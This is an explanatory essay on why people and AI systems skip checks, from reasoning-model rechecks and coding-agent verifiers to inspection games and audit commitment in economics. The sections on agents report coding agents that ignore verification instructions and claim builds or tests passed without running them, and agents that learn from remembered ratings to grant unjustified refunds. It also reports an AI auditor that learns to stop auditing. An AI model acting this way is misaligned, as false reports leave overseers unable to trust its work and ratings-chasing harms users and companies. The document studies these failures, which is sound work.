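People who inspect an agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. On a task about the price of annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained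 that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to how often they judged the answer correctly. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display were.

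## AI systems that skip or suppress their own checks

AI systems also leave out checks, for several reasons. A designer may remove checks that seldom find anything, or a system may work out that a check isn't worth running. Some systems ignore an instruction to check. A system may also learn from a run of good results that it doesn't need to check, but a study can show this only if the system's behaviour changes as those results accumulate. Most research so far concerns the first three reasons.

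### Rechecks that rarely find an error

Reasoning models are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and much of it goes back over earlier steps. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four such models on competition mathematics and used GPT-5 to label each step. Roughly a third of the steps, and sometimes more, reflected on the reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, one of the four, 40 to 58% of these reflections rechecked a result the model already had. In most of the other reflections, the model tried a new approach.

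Between 85 and 95% of Qwen3-8B's rechecks only confirmed the earlier result, and the other three models showed a similar pattern. A person labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found that 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) corrected an error. All four models reflected most, as a share of their steps, on MATH500, which is easier than the contest problems in the other sets.

These figures do not show that errors are rare, because Long and colleagues also count a recheck as confirmatory when it misses an error in the earlier result. In the break-even rule's terms, the share of rechecks that correct something is p × d, the base rate of errors times the chance that a recheck finds one. If 10% of rechecks correct an error and rechecks find only half of all errors, then 20% of the results were wrong. The product p × d is the right number for deciding whether to keep the present kind of recheck. But a long list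 of confirmations can come from careless rechecking as well as from reliable work, and careless rechecking is a reason to improve the check.

Long and colleagues then built a controller that suppresses rechecks it predicts are unnecessary. They collected about 10,000 rechecks by the same model on older problems and labelled each by whether it had found an error. When a small classifier detects a sentence that begins a recheck on a new problem, the controller looks up the 30 past rechecks whose surrounding text is most similar. If more than 80% of them found no error, it inserts a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking", and the model usually moves on. The controller does not suppress attempts at a new approach.

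That sentence worked better when it declared the matter settled. After a weaker hint, such as "No need to check", the model often started checking again, sometimes in a loop. But the declaration is based only on the record of similar cases, so if the result is wrong, the model continues, relying on a false assurance.

The researchers tested the controller on three of the models and five sets of problems:

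| Model | Usual accuracy | Change in accuracy: some rechecks suppressed | Change in accuracy: all suppressed | Change in length: some suppressed | Change in length: all suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | +0.5 points | −1.4 points | −8.6% | −11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | −0.9 points | −2.5 points | −7.8% | −11.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | +0.6 points | −1.7 points | −8.9% | −12.7% |

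Selective suppression achieved most of the shortening that full suppression did, with little or no loss of accuracy. It raised accuracy in six of the 15 combinations of model and problem set and lowered it in eight. Two of the sets contain only 30 problems each, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and the small gains in accuracy are probably noise. Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

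Rechecks prevent some wrong answers, even though most find nothing. Suppressing all of them saves Qwen3-8B about 1,290 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per problem but lowers its accuracy by 1.39 percentage points. Keeping them therefore uses about 93,000 tokens for each additional right answer, or eight times the length of an average solution. That many tokens are hard to justify for a practice problem but well worth using if somebody is going to build something from the answer.

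An earlier paper, *First Try Matters* (2025) by Kang and colleagues, found that after reasoning models first reach a candidate answer, further verification rarely changes it. Their method stops the reasoning at that point. According to Long and colleagues, this shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, while a selective version saved 24.5% and lost 2.9 points. Long and colleagues suspect that stopping all further reasoning also removes new approaches that would have corrected a wrong answer. They may be right, but the larger accuracy loss is not necessarily a worse tradeoff. Stopping the reasoning saved about 119,000 tokens for each right answer lost, compared with 93,000 for suppressing all rechecks. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures have different starting accuracies.

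### What mathematics benchmarks leave out

These benchmarks weight every problem equally, so average accuracy measures how many errors get through but not how much harm they do, and the break-even rule requires both.

Rare errors are also too few to show up in the accuracy results. Each model made about 2,300 attempts in each setting. If selective suppression caused one more serious error in every 1,000 attempts, it would add two or three errors and lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy on individual problem sets moved by as much as four points.

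But one more error per 1,000 problems could outweigh the saving. Selective suppression saves 975 tokens per problem with Qwen3-8B, or 975,000 tokens per 1,000 problems. Assuming a price of $10 per million tokens, that is just under $10. A wrong answer to a contest problem would not cancel that saving, but a wrong dose of medicine or a deleted database would, because it costs far more than $10.

The 80% threshold does not vary with such differences. A recheck that has a 20% chance of finding an error is worth skipping only if the error would cost less than five times as much as the recheck. In the first worked example, where a check costs 1 and finding a fault saves 250, a recheck is worth doing if more than 0.4% of similar ones found an error. The threshold for suppression would have to be 99.6% instead of 80%.

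Thirty past cases are also far too few to support that threshold. If all 30 rechecks found no error, the true share that find one could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. To support the threshold, the controller would need about 750 similar rechecks, none of which found an error. Long and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they raised the threshold, until it levelled off at about 95%, while the saving shrank.

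The controller bases its decisions on a fixed record of past results, which its designers gathered while every recheck was running. If an operator kept updating the record from live use, suppressed rechecks would add nothing to it, and the controller could then have the same problem as any agent that learns only from its own checks.

### A small model that decides which steps need a check

The best case for skipping most checks comes from coding agents, which solve a software problem through dozens of small actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action before the agent takes it. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead; otherwise it proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best of them. Zou and colleagues call this comparison "verification", so a check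 here can replace the agent's choice as well as approve it.

They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the results were:

| Verification | Steps verified | Problems solved | Cost relative to no verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by the small model before training | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
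| Selected steps, by the trained small model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

With selective verification, each additional solved problem took about as many resources as five ordinary attempts, compared with about 135 when the small model verified every step. The method also helped another agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although Zou and colleagues had not trained the small model on that agent's actions. The agent solved 74.3% of problems, up from 72.6%, with 3.6% of its steps verified.

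Verifying more steps could lower the success rate. On a harder set of 202 problems, one version of the trained model solved 72.3% when it verified about one step in 200 and 67.2% when it verified every step. With no verification, the agent solved 68.5%. A verifier that compares near-identical actions sometimes replaces a good one with a worse one. In the break-even rule, this harm from false alarms belongs in c.

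Which steps were verified mattered more than how many. In a pilot study, the system solved 75.0% of problems when it verified every fifth step, slightly fewer than when it verified none. It solved 76.6% when it verified only the closing phase, which made up 4% of steps. These were single runs and the differences were only a few problems, but the results are consistent with the advice to apply the break-even rule separately to each recognisable kind of case.

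The main gain of 1.7 points is also modest. It amounts to about nine problems out of 500, and repeated runs of the same set-up typically varied by about one point. Zou and colleagues chose the score threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on problems from the same benchmark, which may inflate the result. They also count the small model's running cost as zero.

However, the small model looks at every step, so the agent skips only the more resource-intensive check. If the agent's work got worse in a way the small model could recognise, scores would fall and verification would increase.

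### An AI reviewer that weighs the cost of checking

In both of these systems, a separate program decides when to check. Lijo left that decision to the reviewer, an AI model that checked briefs drawn from company filings. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The filings were made after the models' training data ended, so the reviewer could not already know the answers. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped.

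The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours. Nine lookups cover the whole brief, so a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time on average if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, its behavior almost exactly matched the result of that calculation. At 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, where a full check is only slightly better than none, it looked up all nine lines in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in every review. Overall, it made either no lookups or nine in 96% of reviews. At 2%, it wrote out the comparison of costs in every review where it made at most one lookup.

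This switch is abrupt, whereas the search model predicts that the search shortens gradually. The switch also gave up a small gain. With a single lookup, the reviewer found 32% of the planted errors, because it was good at guessing which line looked wrong. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup takes 3 minutes and averts an average loss of 9.6 minutes, which is a better return than nine lookups, which take 27 minutes and avert 30.

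In the test where Lijo understated the error rate, the reviewer worked from a figure of 3% when the true rate was 30%. It correctly calculated that, at 3%, a full check would take 27 minutes and save only 18, so skipping the check was locally rational. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when it knew the true rate. It saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it let through led to a loss of 135 minutes.

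The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so every escaped error came from a failure to look. The reviewer did not become more willing to accept a figure it had seen to be wrong. People who search for rare targets, by contrast, also demand more evidence before they report what they see.

Warning the reviewers made little difference. Lijo gave some reviewers the false 3% and told them to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then looked up nothing. A wrong figure got through in 17.5% of briefs. Lijo cites similar results from AI code review, where removing misleading descriptions restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning the reviewer about them did not.

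When the reviewer, Sonnet, had no error rate to go on, it checked too much. In a separate test, it checked every line of 20 drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku had made no errors in 140 briefs, about twice the 67 clean audits needed to justify skipping the review at these stakes. A reviewer with access to that record would have been right to stop checking.

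Lijo's experiment tested one model on planted errors, with costs written into the instructions. The instructions also gave the reviewer the error rate, and each session started afresh, so the experiment doesn't show learning.

### When agents ignore an instruction to check

Agents also skip checks that their instructions explicitly require, and sometimes report having done them. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates coding agents on the whole session record, not only the final code. Its test runs 16 programming scenarios twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a mildly rude one. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, reviews each of the 32 sessions.

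The published report on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives the most detail. In at least 10 of the 32 sessions, the agent broke an instruction about verification. It ran narrower tests than the user had requested, skipped a required analysis, or stated that all checks had passed when some had failed or could not run. The judge also found overstated or unverifiable claims of validation in 13 sessions. In some of these, the agent reported a successful build without running one.

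Gemini was one of the weaker agents in this test, but stronger ones had related faults. The judge criticised GPT-5.5 for tests that did not cover the code it had changed, and for marking a task as done without reproducing the original failure. The counts are approximate because an AI judge made them, and Podivilov and colleagues have not yet measured how well the judge agrees with people. The company behind the benchmark also sells a coding assistant.

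Falsely reporting a check can do more damage than openly skipping it, because other people rely on the report. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are faulty and its tests would find 80% of the faults, leaving 0.4% of changes faulty. A human reviewer whose break-even rate is 0.5%, as in the first worked example, would be right to skip a second check. But if the agent reported the tests without running them, 2% of changes are still faulty, and the reviewer has skipped a check that would have saved 3 per case. The reviewer reasoned correctly from a false statement, much as Lijo's AI reviewer did.

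The report describes an agent that fails to follow a checking procedure, along with many instructions unrelated to checking, such as how to begin a message or when to wait for approval. It does not describe an agent that checks carefully at first and less carefully after many clean results, and nothing in these sessions suggests that the agent had learned to skip checks.

A larger study of real projects also suggests that coding agents follow instructions unevenly. Developers often write standing instructions for these agents in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched 621 versions of such files with 6,541 code changes by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They used a language model to write small programs that tested whether a change followed an instruction.

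Of the 2,053 instructions that could be tested against at least one relevant change, agents followed 54.4% every time, 37.3% never, and 8.3% some of the time. Inspecting a few instructions therefore gives little idea of whether agents follow the rest.

Part of this split comes from small samples. A quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change, so their results could only be 0 or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

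Errors in the test programs may widen the split too. Voria and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs and found that 71% tested their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which can make agents appear never to comply. Many programs also reported compliance unless they detected a violation, which pushes measured compliance towards 100%.

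If agents gradually learned to drop an instruction, they would follow it in early changes but not in later ones, and many results would lie between the extremes. The split therefore fits agents that follow some instructions and ignore others from the start. The evidence is weak because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes and the study did not look for trends over time.

The study also provides little evidence about checks. Voria and colleagues had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for suspicious code), because the finished files don't show whether the agent did so. The closest category is instructions about testing, which mostly concern the test files. Agents followed these 49% of the time on average, compared with 64% for instructions about how to write the code. A project that can enforce a rule automatically, for example by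 rejecting changes that fail its tests, doesn't have to rely on the agent's reading of the instruction file.

### Agents that learn from remembered success

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, show agents changing their behaviour because of past results. They studied agents that improve themselves by keeping a memory, retraining or building new tools, and they call it "misevolution" when this makes an agent less safe.

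In one experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and remembered what it had done and how customers had rated it. The researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

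This comes close to learning to skip a check, because an agent that grants refunds freely has no reason to examine whether a claim is justified. The customer's rating went into the agent's memory immediately, but the company's loss was never recorded there, so the record was misleading even though every entry was true. The agent also switched after one rewarded mistake, much faster than a Bayesian learner, which lowers its estimate of the risk gradually over dozens of clean checks. The exact timing is uncertain, though, because there were only ten test queries at a time.

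A second experiment tested the effect of memory more directly. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the seven models tested behaved unsafely. With it, in more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned high ratings over what the user or the company needed. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The comparison shows that the history caused the change, but not how often agents build up such a history by themselves, because the researchers wrote it.

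Memory of ordinary work can also weaken an agent's caution. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% after it had summarised strategies from three rounds of normal programming tasks, although the model itself had not changed. An agent has to notice that a request is harmful to refuse it, but these figures can't show whether the agent stopped examining requests or examined them and complied anyway.

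Retraining had a similar effect on an agent that operates a computer. The agent at first avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, but it clicked on them after it had trained itself on tasks of increasing difficulty.

Reminders helped, but by very different amounts. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and judge each case afresh, unsafe choices in the cases with a rating history fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. They also tested whether agents would notice malicious code hidden in public software they were about to adopt as a tool. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the malicious samples, but 69% once its instructions told it to assess safety first. That test didn't involve memory, so the model had just omitted the check, and a reminder largely fixed that. The habits that came from memory seem to have been harder to correct,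 although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

None of these experiments recorded whether an agent stopped doing a required check after the check had found no fault many times. Researchers could test this by giving an agent with a memory a check that leaves a log entry, holding the fault rate fixed, and counting skipped checks after 10, 100 and 1,000 clean results. They would then wipe the memory of some of the agents and continue. If those agents went back to checking while the others kept skipping, the skipping was learned. If all the agents skipped equally often from the beginning, they were failing to follow their instructions, and the clean results did not cause the skipping.

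## Why auditors stop auditing when rules are obeyed

The faults in the earlier sections, such as a bad circuit or a tumour, mostly arose by chance. Other faults are choices, as when a taxpayer hides income, a builder leaves out some of the steel, or an AI system passes off a guess as an answer. People cheat less when they are more likely to be checked, and less cheating makes checks less worthwhile. If audits deter everyone, they find nothing, and an auditor that weighs costs against benefits has a reason to stop.

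### The inspection game

The simplest model of this problem is the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply with a rule and the other whether to pay for an inspection. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply it to two AI models in training, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that can check the answers. The rewards are numbers that make some behaviour more likely during training, so neither model has to think about them. Their basic version uses these quantities:

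- Ω, the solver's gain from misconduct.
- r_A, the solver's reward if an audit finds its answer sound or if there is no audit, and r_M, its lower reward if an audit exposes misconduct.
- r_catch, the auditor's reward for exposing misconduct.
- r_audit, the cost of an audit.
- r_fp, an extra penalty for auditing a sound answer.

Suppose that Ω is 1, r_A is 0, r_M is −10, r_catch is 20, r_audit is 1 and r_fp is 0. Each cell below gives the solver's payoff and then the auditor's:

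| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Cheat | −9, 19 | 1, 0 |

No cell in the payoff table is stable. If the solver cheats and the auditor never looks, the auditor can gain 19 by starting to audit. The solver would then lose 9 by cheating, so it complies. Each audit now finds nothing and lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, so the auditor stops, and the solver can again gain by cheating.

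The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is one where both act partly at random. Cheating brings the solver Ω for certain but loses it r_A − r_M if there is an audit. The solver is indifferent when these balance, which gives the audit rate

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 1/10.

The auditor is indifferent when its average reward for catching cheats equals its average cost. That happens when the share of sound answers is

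p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 19/20.

The auditor checks 10% of answers and the solver cheats in 5%. That 5% is the auditor's break-even rate, the cost of an audit divided by the reward for catching a cheat. If cheating were any rarer, the auditor would stop checking, and if it were more common, the auditor would check everything. An auditor that decides case by case therefore cannot keep cheating below that rate for long.

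### The paradox of penalties

If the gap between r_A and r_M doubles to 20, so that getting caught is twice as bad, the equilibrium audit rate halves to 5%. The solver still cheats in 5% of cases, because p_align depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In this "paradox of penalties", a heavier penalty would deter cheating if the audit rate stayed the same, but the auditor responds by checking less. The share of answers with undetected misconduct rises slightly, from 4.5% to 4.75%.

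The political scientist George Tsebelis made the paradox famous. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), he used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". This is the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk, like the weather. A driver who considers only the chance of a speeding ticket makes this mistake, and so does a legislature that raises the fine and assumes the police will patrol as before.

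Reducing cheating in this model requires changing the auditor's payoffs. If an audit costs 0.5 instead of 1, cheating falls from 5% to 2.5% while the audit rate stays at 10%.

Real people and learning systems may never settle at this equilibrium. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the crime and inspection rates circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Crime grows while inspections are rare, until more inspectors find it worthwhile to inspect. Crime then falls, and inspectors stop inspecting again. Over a full cycle, the average rates equal the equilibrium rates, so the paradox still holds on average.

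In smaller populations, chance eventually wipes out one of the two behaviours on each side. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that high penalties then usually eliminate crime. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, and intermediate penalties work worst. If inspectors are very scarce, the penalty again stops mattering and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. With the payoffs above, crime takes over if it starts below 5%, because inspectors stop inspecting while it is rare, and dies out if it starts above 5%.

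These results depend on people only copying others. Once nobody in the model commits crimes, there is no criminal left to copy, but real people can think of cheating for themselves, so a permanent end to crime seems unlikely outside the model. The danger that inspectors give up while crime is still rare is more realistic. Laboratory experiments support part of the paradox, since higher penalties do lead to fewer inspections, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

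### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that no fixed set of rewards would reliably keep both models behaving well, so they built a controller that changes the rewards during training. They tested it on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for code. One copy, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, sees the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent.

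Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained first and then the auditor, under one of eight reward profiles. The controller then scored the pair on held-out problems. A correct program the auditor left alone scored 1, a wrong program it caught scored 0.5, a refusal scored 0.1, a false alarm scored −0.3 and a wrong program it missed scored −1. The controller treated the choice of profile as a bandit problem, favouring profiles that had recently scored well but still trying the others.

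The researchers call a wrong program a hallucination if the solver submits it instead of declining. At the end of training, the rates on new problems were:

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, default profile throughout | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing profiles | 28.6% |

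The starting rate was 61.9%, so only the changing profiles made much difference. They cut hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative.

With the default profile, the auditor stopped auditing. In a test partway through training, it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. When silent, the auditor earned 0.05 if the program was right and lost nothing if the program was wrong, while it lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test. The solver then had no reason to decline rather than submit a wrong program, since declining earned 0.1 and so did a wrong program that nobody caught.

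Agarwal and colleagues present this as an inspection game in which the solver improved, so there was less to catch and the auditor stopped checking. But about 60% of the solver's responses to new problems were still wrong programs. The solver may have done better on the training problems, where the auditor's habits formed. It seems at least as likely that the auditor was poor at writing tests that expose bugs and learned to avoid the penalties for bad tests. In the break-even rule, poor tests mean a low d and the penalties mean a high c, which can end checking even when faults are common.

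The changing profiles worked largely by teaching the solver when to decline. The trained solver mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it got 86% wrong, compared with 58% of all problems. But a solver can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. One trained alone, with a reward of 0.1 for declining, declined 97.5% of the time, hallucinated in 1% of responses and solved 1.5% of the problems.

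On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with changing profiles hallucinated in 57% of cases, compared with 84% for the solver trained on right-or-wrong rewards. But the first solver declined so many problems that it solved fewer overall, and it scored worse than the untrained model on the researchers' own scale of value.

The experiment also doesn't show that the controller's choices mattered. Over the 80 rounds, it used each of the eight profiles eight to 11 times, about as often as random picking would, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Variety alone may have kept the auditor active, but the researchers report no comparison with random switching. They also trained each version only once.

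### What an auditor gains by committing

In the inspection game, the auditor decides case by case whether an audit is worthwhile. It would do much better if it could commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose the 20 for a catch is a loss that the audit prevents and that the auditor would otherwise bear. At equilibrium, the auditor loses 1 per case on average, whether it audits or takes a 5% risk of losing 20. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of cases, the solver stops cheating, and the auditor loses only about 0.1 per case.

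Commitment also removes the paradox. Doubling the penalty now lets the auditor halve its audit rate without bringing back cheating, so its cost falls to 0.05. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a more general result for an agency whose applicants may misreport their circumstances to receive a benefit. If the agency commits to its audit rates, heavier penalties and cheaper audits can never make it worse off, even if the applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it.

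Commitment also helps an inspector who has a limited number of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods, as might happen under a treaty. Without commitment, both sides act at random in each period while inspections and intended violations remain. If the inspector commits to the same random strategy, the other side obeys the law while inspections remain.

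### Why the best audits are random

Economists have worked out what an auditor who can commit should do when the other side reports private information, such as its income. They call this problem costly state verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied two people who agree on a contract before one of them learns his own income. The other can verify that income only through a costly audit.

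Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on income, because the person who knows the income would report whatever amount led to the smallest payment. The contract therefore sets a fixed payment, and anyone who wants to pay less has to accept an audit. Townsend showed that under certain conditions the best contract of this kind requires audits only when income is below a cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, where lenders don't inspect a firm's accounts unless it defaults. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the insurer doesn't investigate small losses because customers don't claim for them.

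Townsend assumed at first that a low report always leads to an audit, then showed that a random audit can be better for both sides. An example based on the two-income model in *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008) shows the saving. A firm has an equal chance of earning 100 or 20. It owes an investor 50 if it earns 100, and 20 if it earns 20. An audit costs the investor 10. If the audit exposes a false report, the investor receives the 50 it was owed and the state takes the other 50 as a fine, leaving the firm with nothing.

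A firm that earned 100 pays 50 if it tells the truth. If it claims to have earned 20 and the investor audits a share m of such claims, it loses 100m + 20(1 − m) on average. It has no reason to lie if

100m + 20(1 − m) ≥ 50,

which means that m must be at least 37.5%. Auditing every low report would buy no extra honesty and would waste 6.25 per low report.

The more a liar stands to lose, the fewer audits the investor needs. In Townsend's model, the audit rate can be almost zero if being left with nothing is bad enough. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) study audits of people whose wealth is unknown. They find that efficient audits are generally random and become less likely as wealth rises, and that refunding some money after an audit is generally efficient. Mookherjee and Png (1989) reached a similar result for people who dislike risk. In Menichini and Simmons's summary, the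 auditor should audit at random and reward those who prove to have told the truth. A reward makes honesty more attractive without requiring more audits.

### The temptation to skip the audit

Suppose the investor in the example has announced an audit rate of 37.5%, the firm believes it, and a report of 20 arrives. The report must be true, because a firm that earned 100 would have said so. An audit would cost 10 and recover nothing, so the investor does better to skip it, and likewise for every later report. But if firms expect the investor to skip audits, those that earned 100 will claim to have earned 20.

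| Investor's policy | Firms that earned 100 and lie | Low reports audited | Investor's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to auditing 37.5% of low reports | 0% | 37.5% | 33.1 |
| Commits to auditing all low reports | 0% | 100% | 30.0 |
| Decides after each report | 50% | 37.5% | 27.5 |
| Never audits | 100% | 0% | 20.0 |

An investor that decides whether to audit after seeing each report is playing an inspection game with the firm. An audit costs 10 and returns an extra 30 if the report is false, so auditing low reports is worthwhile only if at least a third of them are false. In equilibrium, half of the firms that earned 100 therefore lie. The investor audits the same share of low reports as it would under a binding rule but receives 5.6 less on average. It would receive more even if it had to audit every low report.

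*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) identifies the same difficulty for a regulator that relies on truthful reports. Its solution works only if the regulator can credibly commit to how often it will audit, collect the fines it imposes, and reliably verify the facts.

A promise to audit at random is especially hard to enforce. If the investor skips an audit, it can always say that the report wasn't selected. Ahmadzadeh (2026) notes in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* that a court would struggle to tell whether someone had broken such a promise. The paper adds that political pressure can push a regulator to abandon rules that no longer look efficient.

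Ahmadzadeh studies a regulator that sets pollution standards for firms and can inspect them to learn how cleanly they can operate. If the regulator can commit to both its standards and its inspections, it does best to inspect some firms at random. If it can commit to only one of the two, its best equilibrium has no random inspections, so each report either always leads to an inspection or never does.

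A regulator that can commit only to its standards makes inspections credible by setting standards that leave it worse off if it skips them. It announces that if a firm's report calls for an inspection and none takes place, the firm will face a standard too strict to meet. The firm would then shut down or leave, and the regulator would get nothing.

The investor could do something similar by agreeing that a firm reporting 20 pays nothing unless there is an audit. An audit would then bring in 20 at a cost of 10, so the investor would audit every low report. Firms would tell the truth, and the investor's average income would be 30. That is better than 27.5, but it gives up the saving from random audits. The arrangement also fails if the two sides can renegotiate. Once a low report has arrived, both would gain if the firm paid 15 and the investor skipped the audit, and firms that expect this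 will lie.

### Paying someone else to audit

Another solution is to give the decision to someone who has a reason to audit even when everyone is honest. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that audits income tax returns. The public can verify only totals, not how the government divides its audits among taxpayers, so it can make binding promises only about totals. They show that if the government hands audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, it can do as well as if it had full power to commit. It does worse if it keeps control and makes promises about the same totals.

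In the investor's case, a simple version of the contract would pay a manager slightly more than 10 for each audit, for audits of up to 37.5% of low reports. The manager would pay for the audits and gain from each one, whether or not it found anything. A court would need to know only the number of low reports and the number of audits to enforce this contract.

But a manager paid per audit has no reason to do it well, because a careless audit earns as much as a thorough one. Paying only for finding false reports would encourage a more careful search, but if the policy works, there are none to find. The manager would then earn nothing and, like the investor, stop auditing.

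The manager may also take bribes. A firm that earned 100 and reported 20 loses an extra 80 if an audit exposes it, so it would pay the manager up to 80 to keep quiet. A higher penalty would increase the bribe it is willing to pay. Becker and Stigler proposed in 1974 that enforcers should earn enough from doing their job to make collusion irrational. That would require a reward of more than 80 for each false report exposed, which might tempt the manager to accuse honest firms of misreporting. *Monitoring and Collusion* points out that in practice the threat of lawsuits does more to control auditors than fees that depend on what they report.

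The employer can audit the manager's work or test it with planted violations, but then needs a reason to keep doing so. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models someone who relies on an auditor's work and can verify it. In this model, the auditor's effort rises in proportion to how much verification that person commits to. Delegation therefore moves the commitment problem from the manager to the employer, where it may be easier to solve because there is one manager to watch instead of thousands of taxpayers.

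Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar but untested safeguard for AI auditors. A judge would examine every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes, without either model knowing which ones. Errors that the auditor missed would then count against it as well as against the solver, so it could no longer avoid penalties by flagging nothing. The designers would still have to keep running these reviews after a long run of clean results.

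Delegation fails most plainly when the delegate shares the interests of the party being inspected. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saved money from the early 2000s by increasingly trusting aircraft manufacturers to certify their own planes. By 2018, Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Defective software on its 737 MAX then caused two crashes within five months, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

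### A reputation for vigilance

Wagner and Knoepfle show that an inspector who deals with the same firm over a long period may need neither a binding rule nor a manager. In their model, a firm stays in or out of compliance until a random shock arrives, such as a machine breaking down or a key employee leaving. The firm will probably be in compliance after the shock if it is making an effort when the shock arrives, and won't be otherwise. The firm knows its own state and reports it to the inspector, who can verify it only by paying for an inspection.

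In the best equilibrium for the inspector, the firm always makes full effort and reports honestly. While the firm reports compliance, the inspector visits on a fixed schedule that the firm knows in advance. If the firm reports a failure, inspections stop and it pays a steady fine until it recovers. Reporting a failure early leads to a smaller penalty, because otherwise the firm might hide the failure and hope to fix it before the next inspection.

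The inspector keeps inspecting to protect its reputation. If it skips a scheduled visit, the firm notices, concludes that nobody is watching, and stops trying to comply. Skipping one inspection therefore saves its cost but loses the benefits of future compliance. Random inspections don't give the inspector this incentive, because the firm can't distinguish a skipped visit from one that was never due. An inspector that can't commit to inspecting therefore gains nothing by making its visits unpredictable.

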